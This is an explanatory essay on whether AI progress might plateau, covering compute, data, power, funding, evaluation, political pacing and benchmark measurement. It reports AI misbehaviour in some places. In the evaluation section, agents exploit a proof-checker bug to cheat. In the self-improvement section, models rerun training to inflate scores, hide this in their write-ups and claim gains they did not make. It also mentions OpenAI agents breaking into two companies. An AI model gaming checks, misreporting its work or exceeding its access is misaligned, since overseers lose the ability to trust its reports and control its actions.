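Where AI progress stops, if it does, depends on what has been driving it. Much of it has come from computing power, and Genewein and colleagues break the growth in computing power over the past decade into three trends. Two make a fixed workload cheaper, as computing per dollar grows 1.5 times a year and the efficiency of algorithms grows threefold. The third is spending on hardware, which grows about 2.5 times a year. The product, 1.5 × 2.5 × 3, is 11.25, which they round down to ten because all three estimates are uncertain. (One estimate for algorithms alone is sixfold a year.) They call the result growth in *effective compute*, which treats an algorithm that needs a third of the computing as equivalent to three times the chips.

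If spending stopped growing, the other two trends would still multiply effective compute by 1.5 × 3 = 4.5 each year, and a tenfold increase would take 18 months instead of just under a year. Growth might be slower than this because the trends depend on one another. Researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments, and with a flat budget they could add experiments only as fast as chips got cheaper. Chipmakers would also have less reason to pay for the next generation of chips.

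### Diminishing returns

A *scaling law* is a formula that researchers fit to past models to predict how a model's error falls as they add computing. For a language model, the error measures how badly it predicts text. The usual formula is a power law. Suppose that error is proportional to *C*^(−0.05), where *C* is the amount of computing and the exponent is only an illustration. Ten times as much computing then multiplies the error by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, which cuts it by 11 percent. The next tenfold increase cuts the remaining error by another 11 percent. Halving the error takes about a million (2^20) times as much computing.

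| What keeps growing | Effective compute, per year | Time for a tenfold increase | Time to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware per dollar, spending and algorithms | × 11.25 | 11 months | 6 years |
| Hardware per dollar and algorithms | × 4.5 | 18 months | 9 years |
| Hardware per dollar only | × 1.5 | 6 years | 34 years |

The error falls at each of these rates, but developers have to multiply their resources again for each further 11 percent cut. A laboratory that neither added computing power nor improved its algorithms would make no progress.

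Small cuts in error can matter a lot. By OpenAI's figures, log-perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell by only 23 percent between GPT-3.5 and a model that began to solve long-standing mathematical problems. No formula predicts what a model could do after another 23 percent drop. Genewein and colleagues add that scaling laws have predicted results well over a limited range, but some of the trends eventually flatten and others break down.

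The press already declared scaling dead in late 2024, after companies reportedly got disappointing returns from larger pre-training runs, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* The cool reception of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, seemed to confirm this. But developers got large gains from post-training and test-time compute instead. Those methods have limits too. According to Genewein and colleagues, a present-day model's answers fairly soon stop improving as it gets more time on a question.

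### Running out of text

Under a common recipe for pre-training, developers increase the size of the model and the amount of training text in the same proportion, and the computing needed grows as the product of the two. Computing for the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year, so under this recipe the training text must double each year, but the amount people write does not. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that suitable text could run out this decade, and the forum post *Slowdown After 2028* predicts that developers will find no more natural text once this decade's models have used what exists.

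Models can produce far more text than people can, but quantity alone does not help much. When developers train each model on the unfiltered output of the one before, performance can level off and even get worse, because each model learns the previous one's mistakes and loses some of the rarer material.

Developers can remedy this by improving a model's output before training on it. A model might work for a long time on a thousand mathematical problems while a checking program discards the wrong solutions. Developers then train the next model on the correct ones, so that it finds such answers quickly and has more time for harder problems. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero similarly reached superhuman play at chess and Go by learning from games against itself. Simulations and conversations with users can also supply training data.

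All of this works best where a computer can tell a good answer from a bad one. No program can reliably judge a eulogy or a plan to reorganize a hospital, so for such tasks developers still depend heavily on what people have written. The shortage of text will therefore probably slow progress unevenly rather than stop it. Genewein and colleagues also lean toward calling the shortage a friction. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, from September 2025, argued that data, like hardware and energy, could keep growing on trend until 2030.

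### Power, chips and money

More computing also requires more electricity and data centers. AI uses tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York State, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The largest known AI data center, Amazon and Anthropic's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, has about 1.1 gigawatts of power and cost about $35 billion, according to Epoch AI. The record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

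Larger data centers take longer to build. Elon Musk's company xAI finished Colossus, which held more than 100,000 chips, in 122 days. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a very large data center usually takes one to three years, and that Hyperion, a Meta site of more than 1.5 gigawatts, takes four to five. A company that must commit four years ahead is betting on what models will be worth by then, so it has more reason to expand cautiously.

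In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* concluded that training runs of about 2 × 10^29 operations would probably be possible by 2030, and that power would run short first, followed by capacity for making chips. That limit is about 400 times the size of the largest run in Epoch's list of key findings, for xAI's Grok 4, which took about 5 × 10^26 operations. But training runs have grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and at that rate developers would reach the limit in less than four years.

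Chip supply is growing quickly, but more slowly than before. Epoch AI finds that the new AI computing capacity that chipmakers sell each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Signs of further slowing are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Another reason to doubt them is that the total computing power of the TPUs Broadcom shipped, which are AI chips designed by Google, doubled from the second quarter of 2026 to the third. Extra chips also help less if they sit idle until data arrives from memory or other chips, a problem that gets worse as clusters grow.

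Money looks like the tighter limit. Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle have been raising their capital spending by about 70 percent a year, while their operating cash flow has grown by about 23 percent. Epoch AI estimates that, on these trends, spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026 (The Decoder, *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*). At Amazon, the cash left after capital spending fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion in a year, according to The Next Web (2026). The five companies have turned to debt, new shares and leases, and Alphabet raised $85 billion from shareholders.

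Investors can cover the gap between AI spending and revenue for some years, but not if spending keeps growing at its present rate. In July, Wall Street forecast about $730 billion in AI capital spending for 2026, according to The Next Web. If spending rose by 70 percent a year, it would reach roughly $6 trillion in 2030, about a fifth of current annual American GDP. AI would need enormous revenues to justify that. It may earn a good deal, since demand for chips still exceeds supply and the laboratories keep buying. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's plans already imply a slight slowdown. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* calculates that if the company reaches 12 gigawatts by the end of 2027, its capacity will have grown 2.5-fold a year since 2025, compared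 with threefold a year before that.

*Slowdown After 2028* forecasts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, so that repeating the increase of roughly the past six years would take 20 to 25 years. The arithmetic is plausible. If budgets stop growing, compute for the largest training runs grows only as fast as chips improve, by a factor of 1.5 a year instead of four, and a fourfold increase takes 3.4 years instead of one. The forecast excludes better algorithms, which would shorten the wait.

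A shortage of money or electricity would slow progress, perhaps sharply, without stopping it. Suppose investors grew nervous and spending fell by half in a single year. Effective compute for new projects would still rise to 0.5 × 1.5 × 3 = 2.25 times its previous level that year if researchers kept improving algorithms at the same rate.

### Ideas that get harder to find

Algorithms are the largest of the three factors, and they depend on researchers having good ideas. In most fields, researchers find the easy ideas first. Genewein and colleagues cite a 2020 estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that sustaining Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, took about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s.

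Moore's law nevertheless continued because the industry kept hiring researchers. When ideas become harder to find, progress slows only if the field can't add researchers fast enough. If models become good enough to do research, AI laboratories may be able to add researchers much faster than chipmakers could. Genewein and colleagues point out that a laboratory could run about 20 times as many copies of an artificial researcher within hours by reassigning computers from other jobs. Without reassigning any, the same increase would take a little over a year at the present growth rate of effective compute, or about two years if spending stayed flat.

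This reply has two weak points. First, OpenAI's agents still fail at more than half of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, so they cannot yet replace human researchers. Second, research also requires experiments. If testing an idea means training a large model for a month, 18 times as many researchers will mostly create a longer queue for the same machines. To speed up progress, they would have to choose better experiments, and copies of one model may all choose the same ones.

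This constraint has always been present and is unlikely to halt progress by itself. It would matter most if money were also short, since flat budgets would limit both experiments and salaries. *Recursive self-improvement*, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, could more than offset the constraint.

### What the current method may lack

The constraints so far are matters of quantity, but progress could also halt for lack of an idea, which no amount of hardware can replace. For example, if a model can read only a fixed length of text at once and cannot look things up, a faster chip will not help it use a fact outside that text.

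The best-known gap is in *continual learning*, the ability to keep learning after training. GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories because it lacks this ability. Developers could keep adjusting a model's weights after every conversation, but new lessons tend to overwrite old ones, which researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*. A model that learned one firm's filing system might get worse at French. Developers usually work around this by giving the model notes and very long texts to read, but long texts take a lot of computation. A *transformer*, the usual design for language models, compares every piece of text with every other piece, so twice the text takes four times as many comparisons. In newer designs such as Mamba, computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text.

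Genewein and colleagues report fairly broad agreement that the present method will not reach human-level AGI without additions of this kind. They think these additions may well come smoothly, since so many people are working on the problem. They are less sure about some other faults: models invent facts, obey malicious instructions hidden in documents, and have trouble representing how uncertain they are. These faults may come from training on large ready-made collections of data, in which case an addition would not fix them. So far, each has become less severe as models have improved.

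An unsolved problem like continual learning could stop progress in a way that expensive electricity could not, but probably only for some kinds of work. If nobody solved it for 20 years, an employer who wanted an assistant that learned the job over time would see a plateau, but a mathematician who brought each problem to a fresh copy of the model might not.

### Concepts that no one has had

Alexander Lerchner, one of Genewein's co-authors, has proposed a deeper limit, which they call the *abstraction barrier*. Today's models learn from words and symbols that people have already used to divide the world into concepts. Lerchner argues that computation alone cannot discover a basic new concept, and that discovering one requires an agent that experiences the physical world and can connect it with symbols. On this view, a model can master and recombine human ideas very quickly without ever adding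 a fundamental one.

Genewein and colleagues imagine training a modern model on the usual quantity of text, but with only the science that existed before Newton. They think it highly improbable that the model would reason its way to general relativity, since it would have no calculus, no theory of gravitation and no electromagnetism.

It seems improbable that a model trained only on what people knew in Newton's time could develop general relativity, but no person of that time could have done it either. People needed more than 200 years after Newton's *Principia*, and they had telescopes, laboratories and one another's failures to learn from. A fair test would give the model's successors the same advantages. Hassabis's proposal to train a system on what people knew in 1911 is closer to a fair test, because Einstein finished the theory only four years later.

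The theorems that AI has proved since 2025 are some evidence against the barrier. Someone who believes in the barrier can reply that the proofs combine concepts mathematicians already had. The dispute is hard to settle because no one has said exactly when a combination becomes a new concept.

If Lerchner is right, AI could still become expert in every existing field. Groups of systems might also do much more than any one of them. But new basic ideas would have to come from contact with the world, through sensors and experiments, so AI would advance only as fast as experimental science. That would feel like a plateau to anyone used to the pace of 2026, though discoveries would continue.

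### Tests and feedback that cannot keep up

Reinforcement learning needs scores that separate better work from worse. People can provide these scores as long as they understand the work. Once a model outperforms its human graders, the graders may reward answers that only look good. Genewein and colleagues call this the *evaluation problem* and describe it as one of the most plausible obstacles to AI that improves itself.

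Automatic scoring can also fail because a capable system may find faults in it. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment by Paglieri and colleagues in which AI agents had to prove harder and harder mathematical conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent discovered a bug in the proof-checking program that let it swap a conjecture for a trivial one. Other agents picked up the trick and used it on problems that remained unsolved. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organizers and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no power to stop the cheating. This happened even though checking is easiest in mathematics, and a model trained on those scores would have learned to cheat.

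Nobody yet knows how to measure *general* ability above the human level, but developers have some partial remedies. They can have AI write new tests, set systems against each other in contests that only one can win, or use some agents to monitor the rest. They can also measure progress on open scientific problems, which no system can exhaust, but successes there are rare, so a developer may wait a long time to learn whether a change has helped.

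Slow feedback could halt progress in some fields. Developers can use human judges' scores to train a model to be as good at business strategy as the best of those judges. To train it further, they would need to see how companies that follow its strategies perform. If that takes five years, the model can get feedback only about once every five years. Chip design and programming would be much less affected because their results can be measured sooner.

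### Slowing down on purpose

Governments and companies could also decide to hold AI back. Because this limit would be political rather than technical, they could impose it at any level of capability and later lift it.

The idea of slowing AI development, once marginal, reached the leading companies in the summer of 2026. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Modal Labs as well as Hugging Face. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the incident led OpenAI to pause its own model training, and that Altman said the industry might have to pace development to give society time to protect itself.

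A week later, employees of the leading laboratories published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to support international work on the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). It does not request a pause. More than 1,200 people signed at first, and a later count was 1,324 (Willison, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. The signatories want to be able to slow development if they need to, but they disagree about much else (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*).

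Supporters of a slowdown want the government's help because no company gains by slowing down alone. Two laboratories might both prefer a world in which both slow down to one in which both race. But if one slows down, the other can take its customers, and if one races, the other risks losing customers by slowing down. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. An agreement can solve it only if each side can check that the other is keeping its word.

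Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, tried to meet that condition in an essay of September 12. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* describes his plan. First, outside evaluators would work inside each company with nearly the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits to the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei thought even an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risks. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI backed the idea within hours, but the American and Chinese governments, whose support mattered most, did not. According to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump answered that "whoever wins AI wins", and Xi Jinping called the proposal a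 "Cold War playbook".

On November 30, Amodei followed this with an outline for an American law, which Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* summarizes. Companies would have to assess the risks before they train an advanced model or use it internally. Independent testers would examine these models, and the government could block any it judged unsafe. The law would also require evaluators inside the companies and safety thresholds that a company must meet before going further. A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop the next one.

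The waiting period would slow progress only moderately. If a laboratory that produces a new generation of models every six months could do nothing toward the next one during a 90-day wait, its output over three years would fall from six generations to four. In practice it could carry on with older models during the wait, so it would lose less. Anthropic has also put off pre-training its next model by at least six weeks. According to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, Amodei calls this very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay is a real sacrifice for one competitor, but it hardly changes the date at which AI reaches any given level, because effective compute grows by only about 30 percent in six weeks.

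Amodei considers a halt "both infeasible and undesirable". He fears that authoritarian states would get ahead and believes that companies can build AI safely.

Some opponents think the plan goes too far. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, who calls it "regulatory capture". Sacks argues that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, while companies that make many small custom models cannot. A law that applied only to the most powerful models would meet much of this objection, but it would leave out small models that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards, which also worry safety advocates. Sacks's suspicion of Anthropic's motives is harder to dismiss, because the company had sold shares to the public two weeks earlier and would benefit from rules that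 kept out new rivals.

Others think the plan is too weak. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi supports most of it but doubts that it would be effective, since a company could write its risk reports to satisfy the law without taking them seriously. The evaluators already inside the laboratories have not received the full access the companies promised, partly because the companies want to protect trade secrets. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would ban AI too powerful for people to control. Some researchers, however, see no emergency. Mark Riedl of the Georgia Institute of Technology, quoted in Scientific American, complained that the big companies were all joining a "hype train" about recursive self-improvement.

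By early December, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, Congress had passed no law, and the companies had signed only a voluntary accord, at the White House on September 29. That could change in January, when Democrats take control of both houses, although Stanton (2026) writes in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that the White House may still resist. Some Democrats would also restrict hardware, and Guggenheim (2026) reported in July, in *AI’s Economic Reckoning*, that a moratorium on new data centers was becoming a mainstream idea in the party.

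A limit on hardware would not cause a lasting plateau if algorithms kept improving. Suppose a treaty fixed the amount of computing anyone could use to train a model. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, then after five years a developer at the limit would have the equivalent of 243 times the computing it started with. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit or restrict what models can do, as Altman and Brockman propose in calling for a cap on superintelligence relative to people. Either rule would need to cover China as well as the United States. Genewein and colleagues describe coordination on that scale as elusive and perhaps unrealistic.

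They also think that a large, visible accident could make further steps politically impossible even where they remained affordable. OpenAI paused training after a break-in at two companies. A failure that shut down hospitals or a power grid would put far more pressure on governments, which might then agree within weeks to limits they have so far refused to discuss.

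## Where progress might stop, and whether it has begun to

Most of the constraints on AI have nothing to do with human ability. A shortage of electricity or money could halt progress while systems are still worse than an average person at most things, or long after they are better. Genewein and colleagues therefore find it implausible that AI will reach the human level and stop exactly there. They think AI is more likely to plateau before AGI or to pass fairly smoothly from AGI to a weak form of ASI. They have low confidence in this view, which leaves aside the possibility of an intelligence explosion that would make the move to ASI much faster.

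### Why a stop at the human level looks unlikely

Genewein and colleagues define the human level as the median person's performance on most cognitive tasks. Current systems already do some tasks far better than anyone. A system that matched the median person at its weakest tasks would therefore be well past the human level at many others.

They also make a numerical argument. Suppose developers build an AGI but can afford to run only 1,000 copies, and nobody ever builds a better model. If effective compute keeps growing tenfold a year, developers could run 10,000 copies after one year and 100 million after five. At that point, they could instead run a million copies, each a hundred times as fast.

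This example assumes that growth continues after the models stop improving. The number of copies depends heavily on which of the three trends behind effective compute continue.

| What keeps growing | Growth per year | Copies after five years |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware per dollar, spending and algorithms | × 10 | 100 million |
| Hardware per dollar and algorithms | × 4.5 | 1.8 million |
| Hardware per dollar only | × 1.5 | 7,600 |

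Investors might spend less on chips if spending no longer produced better models. But an AGI could do most office work, so companies would have good reason to buy chips just to run more copies. The case in the bottom row is the least likely of the three, and even then the developers would have the equivalent of a large company's staff.

Two of the possible constraints take hold near the human level. Models learn from concepts that people already have and from scores that people give, and either source might stop helping once a model matches those people. Genewein and colleagues accept that the first constraint, the abstraction barrier, lends some support to the idea that progress will stop at the human level, but they think this would happen only if several constraints proved insurmountable.

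The word "exactly" makes their claim easier to accept, since progress is unlikely to stop at any exact level. A stop somewhere near the human level is harder to rule out. Systems might end up much better than people at mathematics but still worse at running a project, and for most employers that would be much the same as a stop at the human level.

### Which tasks large groups do better

Genewein and colleagues do not know whether 100 million human-level systems would amount to an ASI. They expect a large enough group to be superhuman "at least in a quantitative sense", meaning it would do far more work than people can. Whether it would also have better ideas is an open question and probably depends on the task.

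Large groups of AI copies should do well when a correct answer is hard to find but easy to check. Suppose that one copy has a 1 percent chance of proving a certain theorem, and that a program can check the proof. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63 percent with 100 copies and 99 percent with 500. For a marketing plan, no program can pick out the one good attempt. Adding copies also doesn't help if they all have the same blind spot and none of them can find the proof.

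Human groups gain from working in parallel and from having members who know different things. Copies of one model clearly gain from working in parallel too. Developers can give the copies different instructions, but Genewein and colleagues are unsure whether this makes them varied enough to gain from their differences as well.

Groups of AIs might be easier to manage than human companies. Companies need layers of managers because a director cannot talk to every employee, but an AI director could. However, coordination takes more effort as a group grows, and a false belief can spread quickly among agents that trust one another. Genewein and colleagues want researchers to measure how a group's ability rises with its size, as they already do for individual models. Until someone does, the step from many AGIs to an ASI is the least certain part of the paper's argument.

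### How self-improvement could carry progress past a plateau

Recursive self-improvement could end a plateau that human researchers could not. If progress had stopped because an idea was missing, such as a good method for continual learning, AI systems doing research might find it. If money had run short, they might find algorithms that needed less computing.

Genewein and colleagues compare three forms of self-improvement with the ways in which people became more capable. AI can design better models and chips, which resembles a change in genes. It can produce proofs, programs and notes that later systems reuse or learn from, as people do with books. Groups of AI systems can also divide up work and use what they save to specialize further. (Einstein, they point out, could not have developed general relativity if he had needed to farm or hunt for his food.)

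Whether AI progress continues depends on how quickly research speeds up compared with how quickly the problems get harder. Suppose that the first doubling of AI's ability takes a year, that each doubling makes research twice as fast, and that each further doubling requires 1.5 times as much research as the last. The second doubling then takes 1.5 / 2 = 0.75 years, the third takes 0.56 years, and the first five take about three years in total. If the two figures are swapped, so that each doubling makes research 1.5 times as fast but the next requires twice as much of it, the second doubling takes 1.33 years and the first five take almost ten.

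In the faster case, the arithmetic gives infinitely many doublings within four years, which mathematicians call a singularity. Real systems run short of something they need long before that, so their growth levels off and traces an S-shaped curve. Nobody knows at what point AI's growth would level off.

Self-improvement could stall because of constraints that also slow human researchers. Experiments take time and money, new chips require factories, and developers may not be able to produce reliable scores fast enough. Even good scores may not be enough. AlphaZero's scores were perfect, since they were wins and losses, and its progress still leveled off.

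A burst of self-improvement could also fade partway. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models this case, along with gradual progress and a rapid passage from AGI to ASI. Its scale runs from a starting state at 0 to an effective limit at 1, with AGI at 0.5 and ASI at 0.8. From a start in 2026, the model without any self-improvement reaches AGI in 2050 and ASI in 2122. These dates follow from the paper's choice of thresholds, so they are not a forecast, but they illustrate that smooth progress from AGI to ASI could still take 72 years.

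### Whether self-improvement has begun

METR, the research group that measures how long a task AI can complete, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying whether AI was speeding up the company's work. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarizes METR's November 5 report. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It was confident that faster growth in computing was not the cause, and it estimated, with much less confidence, that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration.

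Readers cannot check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful, saying the details might help its competitors. METR also warned that its index covers tasks that are easy to verify, which could exaggerate the improvement. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees said the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, but METR gave these answers very little weight. A person who writes code 12 times as fast may still wait just as long for an experiment to finish.

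The report surprised some specialists. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but it was not confident in this conclusion and had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the study.

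Anthropic's researchers told METR that they use AI mainly as an assistant. Epoch AI tested whether AI could do research without human researchers. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe how Epoch asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published. In the published method, which neither model had seen, an AI teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing on specialized chips, worth thousands of dollars, and no internet access. It had to come up with ideas, write the code, run the experiments and analyze the results.

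GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain. A generous assessment would put this at 35 percent, but Sol's method made training much slower and seems to have borrowed from earlier work. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance, although the model claimed it had.

Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a higher score, and their reasoning shows they knew this would inflate the result. Sol did not mention the repeated runs in its write-up, and Fable 5 mentioned them only in passing. A laboratory that used such a system would need people to check everything, which would remove much of the benefit of automating the research.

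Newer models had probably seen the published paper in training, so Epoch could not use them to test invention. GPT-6 Astra achieved the highest score by partly rebuilding the human method, without acknowledging it. Claude Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it but gave up after several poor results. Neither matched the original, and Fable 5 did not match it either when Epoch gave it the text of the paper. So these models had trouble implementing a good idea as well as coming up with one.

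The comparison is hard on the models in that it measures them against a published method that worked, when most ideas that fail are never published. A typical human researcher with one attempt and the same budget might also have fallen well short. Epoch has reported on only one invention so far but plans to repeat the test with others.

METR compared AI with people on cost, using a public contest in which volunteers try to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that each 1 percent gain in speed cost roughly $2,500 in human labor. METR let six AI models spend up to $10,000 each, and the best two made gains of about 1 and 1.5 percent. AI achieved more than a person for the same money only on small budgets, up to $3,300 at most.

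Companies' own statements fit this picture of partial automation. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol post-trained a smaller model, Luna, from a fairly vague request. Yet OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) puts none of the GPT-5.6 models at the company's "High" threshold for self-improvement. Anthropic said in June that AI could not yet design its own successor without human help, but might do so sooner than most institutions expect. AI that speeds up human researchers can postpone a plateau, but it would probably need to do much better on tests like Epoch's to end one that those researchers could not.

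### Earlier stalls and what followed them

AI has gone through two long periods of disappointment, called *AI winters*. In 1973, the mathematician James Lighthill reported to Britain's Science Research Council that AI had not delivered what its supporters had promised. Britain cut most of its funding for the field, and American military funding fell around the same time. Funding returned in the 1980s for *expert systems*, programs that follow rules taken from interviews with specialists. These systems were expensive to maintain and failed on cases their rules did not cover. The market for the specialized computers that ran many of them collapsed in 1987, and the second winter began.

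Researchers continued with less money and attention. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, but AI that could handle a wide range of ordinary images or text was still years away. In 2012, a neural network won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and the present boom grew out of that result. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing per dollar grew by a factor of about 1.5 a year for six decades. At that rate, a dollar bought about 25,000 times as much computing in 2012 as in 1987. The AI winters are the best historical examples of a plateau, and cheaper hardware was improving the prospects of neural networks throughout the second one.

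The stalls that people have announced since 2024 were much shorter. In November of that year, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model had improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Many people concluded that pre-training had stopped working. The following month, OpenAI released the full version of o1, its first reasoning model, which by METR's measure could complete programming tasks ten times as long as GPT-4 could. OpenAI also kept using pre-training, which it lists among the big bets behind GPT-6 Astra.

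GPT-5 also disappointed many users in August 2025. They saw little improvement, and some missed the older model so much that OpenAI brought it back. But the best models soon became much better at hard problems. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10 percent on FrontierMath's hardest tier. By June, Claude Fable 5 had scored 88 percent, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

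Each of the two recent alarms about a plateau arose from a single method or product, while other ways of improving AI were still working. But two false alarms are weak evidence about the next one, because the earlier AI winters were real and each followed a period of great confidence.

### A forecast of slow progress

In *A Medium Scenario*, published on June 1, 2025, Lenthall-Cleary, Gaboriault and Lopez tell a detailed story of slowing AI progress, which they considered plausible but expected to be wrong in its details. In their story, reasoning models give a temporary boost that is already fading when GPT-5 appears. GPT-6, a modest upgrade, arrives in summer 2026. By the following winter, models improve on difficult new problems only slowly and at great expense, and remain a little less intelligent than an ordinary smart person.

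The scenario was accurate about the date of GPT-6, which OpenAI released in early September. But GPT-6 was more than a modest upgrade, and AI proved several long-standing mathematical conjectures that autumn. The winter described in the scenario has only just begun, so progress could still slow before it ends, but the slowdown would start from a far higher level than the scenario allows.

The scenario was too optimistic about reliability. It has agents becoming about as reliable as people by the summer of 2026, but in November Hong found that none of six leading models met Epoch AI's standard for an employee. Lenthall-Cleary and colleagues correctly predicted that reliability and the ability to solve hard problems would improve at different rates, but they expected reliability to improve quickly while problem solving stalled, and so far nearly the opposite has happened.

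They also predicted that AI research would still be hard to automate in spring 2027. Epoch's experiment suggests they may be right about AI doing research without human help, but METR's study makes it doubtful that AI will affect research as little as their story implies.

### Telling a plateau from a worn-out test

Scores on a test can level off while AI keeps improving, because they are already near the maximum. This is called *benchmark saturation*. Leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. Genewein and colleagues state that saturation is getting faster, citing *When AI benchmarks plateau*, a 2026 study by Akhtar and colleagues.

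A simple model shows how misleading the scores can be. Let *a* be a system's ability and *d* the difficulty of a test, and suppose the score is

score = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−(*a* − *d*)))

If ability starts 4 points below the test's difficulty and rises by 2 points with each generation of models, the scores are 2, 12, 50, 88, 98 and 99.8 percent. Ability rises by the same amount every time, but anyone who saw only the last three scores would think progress had nearly stopped. The first two scores also make early progress look slower than it was.

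*Benchmark stitching* uses this kind of curve to put many tests on one scale. An old test may be too easy for new models and a new test too hard for old ones, but some models in between will have taken both. Their scores show how much harder the new test is, so a statistician can estimate every model's ability and compare models that never took the same test. A real plateau would appear as a flat line on this scale even after researchers added harder tests.

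There is no such flat line yet. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed relies on a linked index of this kind and includes models the company has not released. thezvi concedes that, from public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once with Claude Mythos and otherwise continued at its old rate. The disagreement is over whether progress has sped up. Still, a single index can hide a plateau in one kind of work, and this risk has grown as models' scores on different tests have become less correlated.

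Models have not yet saturated Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from many academic fields. When Phan and colleagues introduced the exam in January 2025, the best model scored 8 percent. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 74.2 percent for Claude Fable 5.2. However, the later model could use tools and the earlier ones could not, so the rise reflects both better models and access to tools. Web access may also let a model find material about the questions.

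Comparing two scores with tools avoids part of this problem. Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* gives Fable 5.1 a score of 65.0 percent with tools in September, so the next version gained about 9 percentage points in roughly two months. A gain of that size does not look like a plateau, although the developer's setup can still affect the comparison.

### How long a task AI can complete

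METR's task-length measure has no fixed top score, so in principle it could track progress for longer than an exam. METR records how long each programming task takes a skilled person and how often a model succeeds at it. It then fits a curve to the results and finds the length of task at which the model succeeds half of the time. Lee gives these estimates:

| Model | Released | Task length at 50 percent success |
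|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the length of tasks that AI models can complete doubled about every five months. Between GPT-5 and Opus 4.6, it seems to have doubled every three months. But METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 ranges from 5 to 66 hours, so the doubling time over that half year could have been anything from about six weeks, which would be a sharp acceleration, to eight months, which would be a modest slowdown.

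The problem has since become worse. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* (Faster, Please!) reports that Claude Mythos Preview reached about 16 hours this spring, at the upper edge of what METR could measure. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) gives three readings for GPT-5.6 Sol in June of 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours, none of which METR considered robust. The measure has saturated in practice because METR has too few tasks that the best models fail.

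Demanding a higher success rate would make the existing tasks useful for longer. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, argues that the 50 percent standard also gives a flattering picture, since few employers would accept work that is wrong half of the time. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the model has a 50 percent success rate on tasks lasting 4 hours and 49 minutes, but that the length drops to 27 minutes at 80 percent success.

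Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects to the tasks. A computer can score all of them, few penalize a mistake severely, and none requires working with anyone else. METR has acknowledged these differences from ordinary work. Witkin also complains that the human times come from a very small group, many of them close to METR. These are good reasons not to read "12 hours" as a day and a half of an employee's job. They matter less for deciding whether progress has stopped, because a biased test can still show a rise if the bias stays the same.

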